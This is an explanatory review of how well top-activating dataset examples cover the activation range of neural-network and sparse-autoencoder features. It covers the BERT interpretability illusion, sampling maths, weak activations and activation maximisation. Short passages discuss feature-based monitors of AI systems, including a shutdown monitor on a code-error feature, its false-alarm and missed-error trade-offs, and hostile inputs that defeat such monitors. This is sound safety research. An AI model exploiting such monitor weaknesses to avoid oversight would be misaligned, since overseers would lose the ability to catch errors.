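# How well dataset examples cover the activation range of neural network features

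## Features, their activation ranges and what examples can cover

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. A feature is one of these numbers, or a number calculated from several of them, and researchers try to find out what it represents. Its value on a given input is its activation. Researchers usually interpret a feature by running the network over a large dataset, sorting the inputs by activation and reading those at the top, called the top-activating examples. If the top twenty are all sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, they label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

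But the dataset is finite, and the top examples are a tiny part of it. An input outside the dataset may activate the feature far more strongly than anything inside it. A quite different kind of input may also activate the feature, but slightly less strongly than the top examples, and so never appear among them. The examples may therefore show only part of the feature's behaviour, which matters to anyone who acts on the label, for instance by setting the feature by hand to change what a model writes, or by raising an alarm whenever the feature activates.

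### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features

The simplest feature is the output of a neuron, one entry in a layer's list of outputs. In image networks, a layer often applies the same small detector at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of values. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, follows common usage in applying the term "neuron" to both cases. To get a single activation per image, the grid has to be reduced to one number, usually its mean or maximum. The choice can change how images rank, because a strong response in only one corner gives a high maximum but a low mean.

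Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A feature has a separate activation at each token, which depends on that token and the ones before it. An "example" for a text feature is therefore a token together with its preceding context.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. So researchers also look at directions. They treat the layer's list of numbers as a vector $x$, choose another vector $w$ of the same length, and take the projection $w \cdot x$ as the feature. A neuron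 is the special case in which $w$ has a single non-zero entry.

There are infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of choosing. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Their encoder computes, for entry $i$ of the learned set,

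$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ a learned number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

with a learned direction $d_i$ for each entry. Training penalises two things, the error in the rebuilt vector and the total amount of activation, and the penalty on activation pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Each entry is an SAE feature; many papers call it a latent. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token. (They multiply $f_i$ by the length of $d_i$ before they call it an activation. This changes the units and leaves the ranking of examples alone.)

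The encoder formula sets a lower limit of zero on the activation but no upper limit. Any upper limit comes from the vectors $x$ that the rest of the network can produce, so it can't be determined from the formula alone.

### How researchers collect and display the examples

Templeton and colleagues took their text examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard public datasets. For every feature, they kept the inputs with the highest activations. They also divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and drew random examples from each. Their displays show short excerpts from the top 20 inputs, with each token shaded from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest). Displays for image features are similar. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, shows dataset images at several activation levels next to an optimised input, which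 is an image or text constructed by search to activate the feature strongly. Other papers call constructing such inputs feature visualisation or dreaming.

The choice of dataset limits which examples can be shown. The text that Templeton and colleagues searched had none of the "Human/Assistant" dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, and they warn that the examples may not clearly show features that concern those dialogues. Räuker and colleagues note that every dataset-based method is limited by the diversity of the examples. Correlations in the dataset can also mislead readers. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a paper on optimised text, describes a dataset in which a subject happens to occur with one language, so that a reader of the examples can hardly tell whether the feature tracks the subject or the language. Even a list of examples that makes sense is weak evidence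 for an interpretation, because top examples often suggest a plausible reading even for an arbitrarily chosen direction (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

### Strength and kind

A feature's activation range is the set of all values it can take over possible inputs, not just those that occur in a dataset. Coverage of this behaviour by examples has two aspects, and examples can do well on one but badly on the other.

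Coverage of strength is how close the dataset examples come to the highest activation that any input can produce. Coverage of kind is how many of the different sorts of input that activate the feature appear among the examples. For example, a feature might respond to river names with activations up to 10, the highest any input can produce, and to chess notation with activations up to 7. If the top twenty examples are all river names with activations of at least 9.5, coverage of strength is almost complete, but the examples include only one of the two kinds of input. The label "rivers" would then leave out chess notation, and a person using the feature to monitor a chess forum would see it activate often without knowing why.

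Suppose a feature responds only to apologies, and its activation grows with each further apology in the same passage. The dataset examples include formal apologies, grudging ones, and apologies in French and in code comments, so a reader sees every kind of input that matters. But people rarely apologise more than twice in a row, so the highest activation in the dataset is 10, while a paragraph of twelve apologies reaches 40. The reader can label the feature correctly from these examples, but they cover only a quarter of its true range. Cardoso and colleagues measure this kind of gap with the activation ratio, which is the activation on an optimised input divided by the highest activation in the dataset, and would be 4 in this example.

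The activation ratio measures only activation strength. There is no equally clean number for how well the examples cover different kinds of input, partly because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. For example, French and English apologies perhaps don't need to be treated as separate kinds when labeling a feature, but they certainly do when building a monitor that has to work in French.

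The river feature also shows why a list of the top $k$ examples leaves out the middle of the range. If the kind of input that activates the feature most strongly is common enough to supply all $k$ examples, no weaker kind appears in the list. A bigger dataset doesn't help and, if anything, makes this worse, because it contains more rivers. Bricken and colleagues write that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their top examples, and that lower activations reveal the mixture. When they graded features for interpretability, they therefore sampled examples from each of 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation.

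One SAE feature responds to Arabic script. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens it fires on are Arabic, but when it is barely active, 25% are. Examples from the top of its activation range therefore lead to a correct label but overstate how often a weak activation indicates Arabic.

The importance of mid-range activations depends on how much they affect the network's output. Bricken and colleagues hold that large activations affect the output more, so interpreting them correctly matters most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested a similar claim on ResNet-50, a photograph classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn, recorded the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on every image in a validation set, and calculated the share of the total change that came from the images with the highest activations. The top 100 images,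 or 0.2% of the set, accounted for about 1.5% of the change on average, and the top half accounted for 77%.

The two findings are compatible because strong activations have more effect each time they occur, but they are rare. An image in the top 0.2% has about seven or eight times the effect of an average image. One of the neurons that Oikarinen and Weng describe is close to a real version of the river feature. Snow and skiing activate it strongly, and dog-like animals activate it less. Their percentages should not be applied to SAE features, because an SAE feature is already at zero on nearly every token, and setting it to zero there changes nothing.

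Sampling from intervals, as Bricken and colleagues do, helps cover the middle of the activation range but does not guarantee that the examples include every kind of input the feature responds to. If a feature responds to both rivers and chess notation, and chess notation makes up one in a thousand of the inputs with activations between 6 and 7, ten random examples from that interval will almost certainly all be about rivers.

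### What a finite sample misses

Suppose a pattern that activates a feature occurs at each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The probability that a sample of $N$ tokens contains no instance of it is $(1-p)^N$, which is approximately $e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. Published searches have used corpora of 3.1 million and 500 million tokens. If a pattern occurs once per ten million tokens, $pN$ is 0.31 for the smaller corpus, and a search would miss the pattern with a probability of about 73%. For the larger corpus, $pN$ is 50 and the probability of a miss is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

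The same formula applies to features that appear inactive. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active in a sample of ten million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. A feature that fires on average once per ten million tokens has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of being counted as dead. We can't determine from this count how many of the 65% are only rare.

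Independence is the weak assumption here, because occurrences cluster in real text. An odd phrase can appear ten times in one document and then not again for a hundred million tokens. If occurrences come in clusters of ten, the number of separate chances to meet the pattern falls by a factor of ten, and the probability of a miss becomes $e^{-pN/10}$. This is 97% for the small corpus and 0.7% for the large one, which is still small but no longer negligible for someone who examines thousands of features.

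Estimating the strongest activation in a corpus requires a different calculation and a stronger assumption, that activations have an exponential tail. The share of tokens with an activation above $a$ then falls off as $e^{-a/s}$ for some scale $s$, and the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws is about $s(\ln N + 0.58)$. This is $15.5s$ for 3.1 million tokens and $20.6s$ for 500 million, so a corpus 160 times as large raises the expected maximum by only about a third. Doubling the smaller corpus's expected maximum would take more than ten trillion tokens.

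The figure of a third treats every token as a draw from the tail. For a sparse feature, only the tokens on which it is active should count, and corpus size then matters more. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 205 hand-picked SAE features, excludes those that fire less than 0.001% of the time. If that percentage is a share of tokens, a feature at the limit would be active on 31 tokens of the small corpus and 5,000 of the large one. Under the same exponential law, its expected maximum would more than double from the small corpus to the large one. For more common features, the larger corpus would raise the expected maximum by a smaller proportion.

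The exponential tail is only a convenient guess. The true distribution may end at some value, in which case more data will not produce activations above it. Or it may have a second peak at much higher activations, made up of one rare kind of input that no small sample contains. A sample that does not reach this peak gives little sign that it exists. *ContextBench* includes a few features whose activations have two peaks.

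The maximum activation in a sample is only a lower bound on the feature's possible maximum, but the sample does limit how often the feature exceeds that value. If $N$ independent tokens produce a maximum of $M$, then with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/N$ of the tokens in the same source of text exceed $M$. For 500 million tokens, this is six in a billion. This doesn't limit how far above $M$ those activations go, and it doesn't apply to text from other sources. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ different twelve-token prompts, so any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

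### Natural, fluent and arbitrary inputs

Most of those $10^{56}$ prompts are junk, and how a feature responds to junk may not matter. So "the highest activation that any input can produce" has to be defined over a specific set of inputs, and the literature uses roughly three such sets.

Natural inputs are those that people produce, such as photographs, web pages and source code. They have no single distribution, and a dataset can omit some kinds, as the data of Templeton and colleagues omitted dialogues. Chat logs and encyclopedia articles are both natural inputs, but a search over one may reveal little about how a feature activates on the other.

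Fluent inputs look like text that could exist, whether or not it does. Researchers measure fluency with cross-entropy, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each actual next token, so lower values mean more fluent text. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) found that twelve-token slices of The Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under the open model Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6 as within the normal range for text. This threshold is generous, because a cross-entropy of 3.7 corresponds to a choice among about 40 equally likely tokens at every step, and one of 6 to a choice among about 400. It also excludes a little real text, such as serial numbers, and admits some text that no one would write. For example,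 a repeated phrase can score as very fluent because the repetition makes each next token easy to predict.

An arbitrary input is any sequence of tokens or any grid of pixel values. Cardoso and colleagues observe that searching over text without a fluency constraint usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words.

A feature's maximum activation over a set of inputs can only stay the same or rise as the set grows. Suppose that a feature reaches at most 10 in the dataset, 14 on any fluent text and 30 on any string. The dataset examples then reach 71% of the fluent maximum and 33% of the arbitrary one. Both figures are correct measures of coverage, and which one matters depends on the use. To describe what a feature does while a model summarises news articles, fluent text is the right reference, and the maximum of 30 matters little. The higher maximum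 does matter for a monitor that has to withstand hostile users, because they can paste in any string. Thompson and colleagues note that real-world inputs often differ from the training data, and that the difference is sometimes adversarial.

### Why researchers search datasets all the same

Although a dataset can miss much of a feature's activation range, researchers collect examples from it rather than construct the strongest input for each feature, mainly because collecting them takes less computation. The network processes the corpus once. At each token, the SAE encoder computes the activations of all its features together, and the software keeps a running list of the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. Thompson and colleagues describe the scan as a fixed amount of computation that a researcher can spread across thousands of features. Optimisation needs a separate search for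 each feature, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of features.

Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per optimisation run on a single graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At that rate, one run for each of the roughly 16,000 entries in the SAEs they used would take 15 days, which is tolerable. One run for each of the 34 million entries in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues would take 85 years of processor time, and more once the larger model is taken into account. One run is often not enough, since these searches can get stuck. If a pass over the corpus took 20 hours on the same processor, it would take as long as 900 optimisation runs, so the corpus would be the better place to start for anyone with more than 900 features to examine.

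Unlike a search for the maximum, a pass over the data also gives ordinary examples from the middle of the activation range and an estimate of how often the feature fires.

Dataset search is less efficient for a few features than for many. A researcher who cares about a single feature must still run the full pass over the dataset, but uses almost none of the results. One who thinks of a new direction after the pass is over may have to run it again. Cardoso and colleagues call dataset search computationally prohibitive for more complex targets, such as circuits or collections of features.

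## What different datasets and lower activation levels show

An easy way to check a list of top-activating examples is to repeat the search on different text. If a feature has one meaning, the new list should resemble the old one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, and often got lists with nothing in common.

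### One neuron, four corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 pieces of text, mostly single sentences, from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset that draws on Wikipedia, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each piece of text, BERT's final layer computes 768 numbers at a special marker that summarize the whole text. The researchers treated each of the 768 as a neuron, so every neuron has one activation per piece of text rather than one per token.

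On the Quora questions, the top examples for neuron 221 are questions about what a song means. On the question-answering passages, they are sentences that open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On the novels, they are sentences in which a character takes something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Someone who searched only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the label would have been different for each dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

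To find out how common it is, they had annotators read sets of ten sentences and record any pattern, meaning any property that at least three of the ten shared, such as a topic or a sentence length. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Some sets held the top examples for randomly chosen directions instead of neurons.

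| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns are not just imagined, since random sentences seldom have them, but they change with the corpus. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average comes from a small sample. The published counts split the 25 neurons into 5, 8, 6 and 6 by corpus, which suggests that each is a neuron paired with one corpus, and that there were fewer than 25 different neurons. Neuron 221 alone shows that the illusion can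 occur, but how often it occurs is uncertain.

They also compared the activation ranges of each neuron's top ten sentences between corpora. The two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, counted over all neurons and pairs of corpora. In these cases, sentences on unrelated subjects can activate a neuron about equally strongly. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activates the neuron more strongly than every top-ten sentence from the other.

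If the activation ranges for two corpora don't overlap, merging the corpora and searching once would produce a top ten entirely from one of them and miss the pattern in the other. A researcher has to keep a separate list for each corpus to see both patterns.

### Where the patterns come from

This is partly because each of the four corpora occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one corpus may therefore be far from the furthest sentences in another, and there is no reason to expect them to share a subject.

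That explains why the lists differ, but not why a list would show any pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues point to local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the edge of a cloud are often each other's neighbours. They tested this by comparing the similarities among the top ten sentences for a direction with the similarities between each of those sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten are simply a cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one (p = 0.0004).

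The difference is in the expected direction, but both overlaps are tiny, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level within either of the two Wikipedia corpora (p = 0.09 and 0.064). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local clusters, which seems stronger than the test can support.

The edges of a cloud also contain some odd sentences. In the Quora corpus, 768 neurons with ten top examples each give 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different questions fill them. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song is a top example for 56 neurons. The 1% of questions furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places. A few unusual sentences are therefore used to explain dozens of neurons, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and even 10%.

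The annotators are another source of error, since some found about three times as many patterns per direction as others (1.6 versus 0.56). But two annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, so their readiness to find patterns can't account for most of the 80%.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If mathematics is a global concept, there is a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, whatever the starting point. If it is a dataset-level concept, the direction works only within the region that one corpus occupies. If it is a local concept, mathematical sentences form a cluster, and no direction leads to steadily more of them.

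A list of ten top examples can look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the rest of the range. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, cut it into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. They looked for tokens whose counts rose through all five groups or fell through all five. Two of the 120 possible orders of five counts fit this pattern, so it would occur by chance 1.7% of the time.

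Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neuron and token passed. But the counts rose in all four corpora, or fell in all four, for only 1.6% of pairs. If the corpora were unrelated, multiplying the rates for the single corpora gives an expected share of about 0.06%, so there really are some global directions in BERT. They are a small part of what a single corpus suggests, however. Of the pairs that pass in a typical corpus, roughly one in seventeen goes the same way everywhere. (The true share is probably higher, since a little noise in one group of one corpus is enough to disqualify a pair.)

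The tokens that most often pass this test in all four corpora are the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". An annotator reading ten sentences would not notice that a neuron tracks the word "can". The sentences may share a more striking property by chance, and the annotator would record that instead. Top examples can also hide a real meaning. If a direction combines ten global concepts and every sentence expresses exactly one, the top ten sentences might include one for each concept and look like a random sample.

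### What follows from the random directions

Annotators found a pattern in the top ten examples for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions. Because these rates are nearly equal, finding such a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction.

Some directions in BERT may still be meaningful despite this result. If the network stores concepts in superposition, single neurons would be no easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, but some other set of directions might be much easier. The result does mean that a claim to have found better directions needs a baseline that goes through the same test. Templeton and colleagues used neurons as the baseline for SAE features. They inspected random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts.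 A blind comparison with random directions would be more directly relevant to the BERT result.

### Later tests with more than one dataset

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) replies directly to the BERT study. It argues that next-token neurons, which raise the probability of one particular next token, should behave consistently because they predict the same token in any context. The top examples it uses also come from at least two of the smaller datasets in The Pile. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one type of text.

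Their argument works for the neuron's output but less well for its input. If a neuron always promotes the word "bank", a researcher knows what it does when it is active, whichever dataset the examples came from. The researcher still doesn't know all the contexts that activate it, and coverage of kind depends on those contexts. Comparing two subsets of The Pile is also a weaker check than comparing four corpora, which separated the meanings of neuron 221.

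*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares The Pile with RPJv2, a dataset of web text, using an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Many features are less active on RPJv2, but the active ones are about equally interpretable on both datasets.

This is reassuring about the features' quality, but it doesn't rule out an illusion like the one in BERT. Neuron 221 was also easy to interpret on each corpus, but the interpretations differed. A direct test would be to write a label from examples in one dataset and check it against activations in the other.

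Some features have hardly any examples to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines SAE features on four corpora and counts a feature as active only if its maximum activation on a corpus exceeds a threshold. Finding 250 active features took a sample of 300 from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, but 2,000 from one for the larger Apertus-8B, so only about one Apertus feature in eight clears the threshold. Each explanation is meant to draw on a feature's ten top sentences, but one is enough, so some explanations rest on fewer than ten. A lower threshold would let in more features with weaker examples, but a researcher who picks an Apertus feature at random will usually need a different or larger corpus before there is anything to interpret.

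Other evidence is more favourable to SAE features. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that a label based on one kind of data can also fit a very different kind. They trained their SAEs on text alone, yet the feature also activates on images of the bridge. It fires strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and has the highest average activation of any feature on each of these sentences. No list of English examples could have shown these kinds of input, but they agree with the label. The comparison with neuron 221 isn't quite fair, because Templeton and colleagues chose the feature for its simple interpretation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues say that many BERT neurons behave like neuron 221.

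### Sampling the whole observed range

A researcher can also keep the same dataset and read examples that activate the feature less strongly. These examples should come from real activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that when a language model writes test sentences from a feature's label, the sentences can miss whole parts of the feature's distribution. For a feature that responds to "stop", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop" and never test "won't stop".

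In the interval sampling by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE features without knowing which were which. The score reflected how well the examples in each interval fitted a hypothesis about the whole feature. Bricken and colleagues regard a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for intervals from SAE features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that the annotator could not form a hypothesis.

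In the BERT study, by contrast, annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons from the top ten sentences alone. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and criteria differ, but including lower activations probably explains part of the gap.

Among SAE features, the higher intervals fitted the hypothesis better than the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the direction they want to find. Suppose the angle is 20 degrees and the rest of the learned direction points along an unrelated concept. The intended concept then contributes $\cos 20° = 0.94$ of its strength to the activation, and the unrelated one contributes $\sin 20° = 0.34$. If both concepts reach the same strength in the data, the top examples will all show the intended concept, and the unrelated one will appear only in the lowest third or so of the range.

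Some apparent mismatches come from the test itself. Bricken and colleagues checked a feature for DNA sequences against a rule that matched only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Above an activation of 6, all ten random examples were DNA. At lower levels, the feature often fired on text that the rule did not match, but in all but two of the cases they display, the text was DNA that the rule had missed, for example because of a space between triplets. The feature also fired on the characters that introduce a sequence, which are not DNA, and switching it off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

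Most concepts are harder to recognise by rule than DNA, so Templeton and colleagues asked a second language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. A score of 3 meant that the label cleanly described the highlighted text, 2 that it was loosely related to that text or related to nearby words, 1 that the relation was vague or further away, and 0 that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. They chose features with simple interpretations, so the scores don't represent typical features. All the strong activations fitted their labels well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened.

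Some examples that activate a feature weakly are closely related to its label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure, which responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, activates weakly on instructions about which through-hole to use for a mechanical part.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline but don't settle on one. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may have failed to separate two concepts, or directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong.

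How to use the weak examples depends on which of these possibilities is true. If weak activations are interference, a reader can ignore them when choosing a label. If they reflect low confidence, the label can stay, with a note that weak activations are unreliable. But if the label is slightly wrong, the weak examples are the most useful ones for correcting it. The trains and ferries alone wouldn't suggest the label "passages", but it might be better than "transit infrastructure", because tunnels, bridges, wormholes and through-holes all let something pass from one side to the other.

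### One meaning above a threshold

A neuron or feature may have a single meaning only above some activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses a relevant method, sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property of the text from at most $k$ neurons. The paper applies it to more than 100 properties. With $k = 1$, a linear classifier can only apply a cutoff to one neuron's activation and decide whether the text has the property by which side of the cutoff the activation falls on.

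In the earlier example of rivers and chess notation, rivers might activate a neuron at between 8 and 10 and chess at between 4 and 7. A cutoff at 7.5 would then detect rivers perfectly, although the neuron has two meanings. If the test data contained no chess, a cutoff at 4 would work just as well, and the neuron would seem to have one meaning over nearly its whole range. So a successful probe with one neuron shows a single meaning above a cutoff, and the position of the cutoff depends on the data.

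The network need not apply such a cutoff. If later layers multiply the activation by a weight, chess notation that activates the neuron at 7 has 70% of the effect of a river that activates it at 10. Calling the neuron a river detector would then be misleading about its role in the network, even though it correctly describes the classifier.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, argue that the usual labelling methods wrongly assume a single concept per neuron, and propose a framework that can give a feature several descriptions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, write that no earlier quantitative study had compared how concepts are spread over activation levels in SAEs and in the models they describe.

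*From What to How* (2025) examines SAE features for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that a feature's interpretability correlates most strongly with its mean activation on its top five images. This suggests that a researcher who browses the features with the strongest activations will overestimate how interpretable the rest are. Because the result compares different features, it doesn't show that a given feature's strong activations are easier to interpret than its weak ones.

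### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the poor fit at low levels. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and say the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve the fit without increasing the SAE's reconstruction error much.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, argues that this gives a false sense of security. It estimates by eye from the published graph that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and that Claude 3 Opus rated the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". If this reading of the graph is right, weak activations are probably not mostly on related landmarks either, because such landmarks should have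 scored at least 1.

The post also argues against equal intervals and favors deciles, each of which contains a tenth of the activations. The difference between the two methods depends on the shape of the distribution. If activations follow an exponential distribution and the feature is active on 100,000 tokens, the lowest of 11 equal intervals contains two-thirds of those tokens, and the upper half of the range contains 0.24%. A display with ten examples from each interval would take about half its examples from that 0.24%. Equal intervals therefore help readers find different meanings along the range, but give a poor picture of a typical activation.

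The same assumption gives a rough idea of how much the weak activations add up to:

| Part of the distribution | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation | Share of total squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 50% | 15% | 3% |
| From the median to the strongest tenth | 40% | 52% | 37% |
| Strongest tenth | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| Above half the maximum (part of the strongest tenth) | 0.24% | 1.7% | 6% |

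If a feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, the relevant column is total activation. Bricken and colleagues can make a good case for proportionality in their one-layer model, apart from a rescaling step, but they say there is no conclusive argument for it in larger models. The weaker half contributes little to the total, as Templeton and colleagues would expect, but so do the activations above half the maximum, where the cleanest examples are. More than half of the total comes from the middle, which a list of top examples leaves out.

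The squared column helps interpret the rounding result. Setting an activation of $a$ to zero moves the rebuilt vector by a distance $a$, which adds roughly $a^2$ to the squared error that Templeton and colleagues use in training. Removing the entire weaker half of a feature's activations would therefore add only about 3% as much error as removing the whole feature, whether or not the model uses the weaker activations. Since reconstruction error should rise only slightly in either case, a small increase is little evidence about whether weak activations have a meaning. The change in the model's own predictions would be a better measure.

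A commenter on the post agrees that the top examples are not a sufficient guide, but argues for weighting activations by their size. The measure would be the sum of the feature's activations on text about the bridge, divided by the sum of all its activations. For example, if 10% of the active tokens concern the bridge and their activations are on average ten times as strong as the others, they account for 53% of the total activation. If they are five times as strong, they account for 36%.

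The Arabic-script feature does well on either measure. Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and accounts for most of its total activation. The feature's weakest activations fit the label poorly, but they still carry information. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active, about 190 times its 0.13% share of the training text.

The same commenter also worries that weak activations of several features might together represent something important, such as deception, though one of Anthropic's interventions on the code-error feature seems to count against this. It is geometrically possible, because many weak activations can add up to a long vector. If 300 features are active on a token, slightly more than the average for Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, and all have the same exponential distribution and directions close to right angles, the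 weaker half add up to a vector as long as a single strong activation, one that a feature reaches on only about one in ninety of the tokens where it is active. This doesn't show whether the model uses such combinations.

Oikarinen and Weng's measurements on ResNet-50 suggest that lower activations matter, but less than higher ones, since the half of the images that activated a neuron less still accounted for 23% of the effect of removing it. A comparable measurement for SAE features would break down the effect of removing a feature by activation level, counting only the tokens on which the feature is active.

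How much the disagreement matters depends on what the label is for. Steering usually sets a feature to a high value, so its behavior at low values matters little. Monitoring is harder. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when its code-error feature fires too much. Its author expects too many false alarms, because the feature also fires on things that are not errors. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors. In a later reply, the author suggests ignoring every activation below about half the maximum. Under the exponential law, that would discard 99.8% of the feature's activations, including any real errors that activate it weakly.

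## Optimised images in vision models and animal visual cortex

Examples from other datasets and lower activation levels cover more of the range that real inputs reach, but they can't show activations above the highest one in the data. Finding those requires searching inputs that nobody has collected. Images are the easiest inputs to search because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. A researcher can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the activation, adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Neuroscientists have used this method, called activation maximisation, on living neurons as well as artificial ones.

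### Following the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method after considering top-activating examples and finding them awkward. It was unclear how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only some of the pixels in each example mattered. So they wrote the task as a search over all images $x$ of a given size:

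$$x^* = \arg\max_{x:\ \|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation, $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Some limit on the norm is necessary because a first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Doubling every pixel value doubles that sum, so without a limit there would be no maximum.

The search has five steps:

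1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on it and calculate the gradient $\partial a / \partial x$, which is the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Replace $x$ with $x + \eta\, \partial a / \partial x$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Rescale the image to the norm $\rho$, for which Erhan and colleagues used the average norm of the dataset images.
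5. Go back to step 2 until the activation stops rising.

The core of this method has not changed, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same update rule. In principle, it also works for an SAE feature in a vision model if the search maximises the value that the encoder computes before applying ReLU. After ReLU, the feature's activation on a random image is probably zero, and small changes to the pixels leave it at zero, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. Erhan and colleagues similarly maximised a neuron's total input instead of its output.

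Gradient ascent can stop at a local peak. To see how often this happens, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images per neuron. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and to similar activations, which surprised them. On patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer converged on a single optimum.

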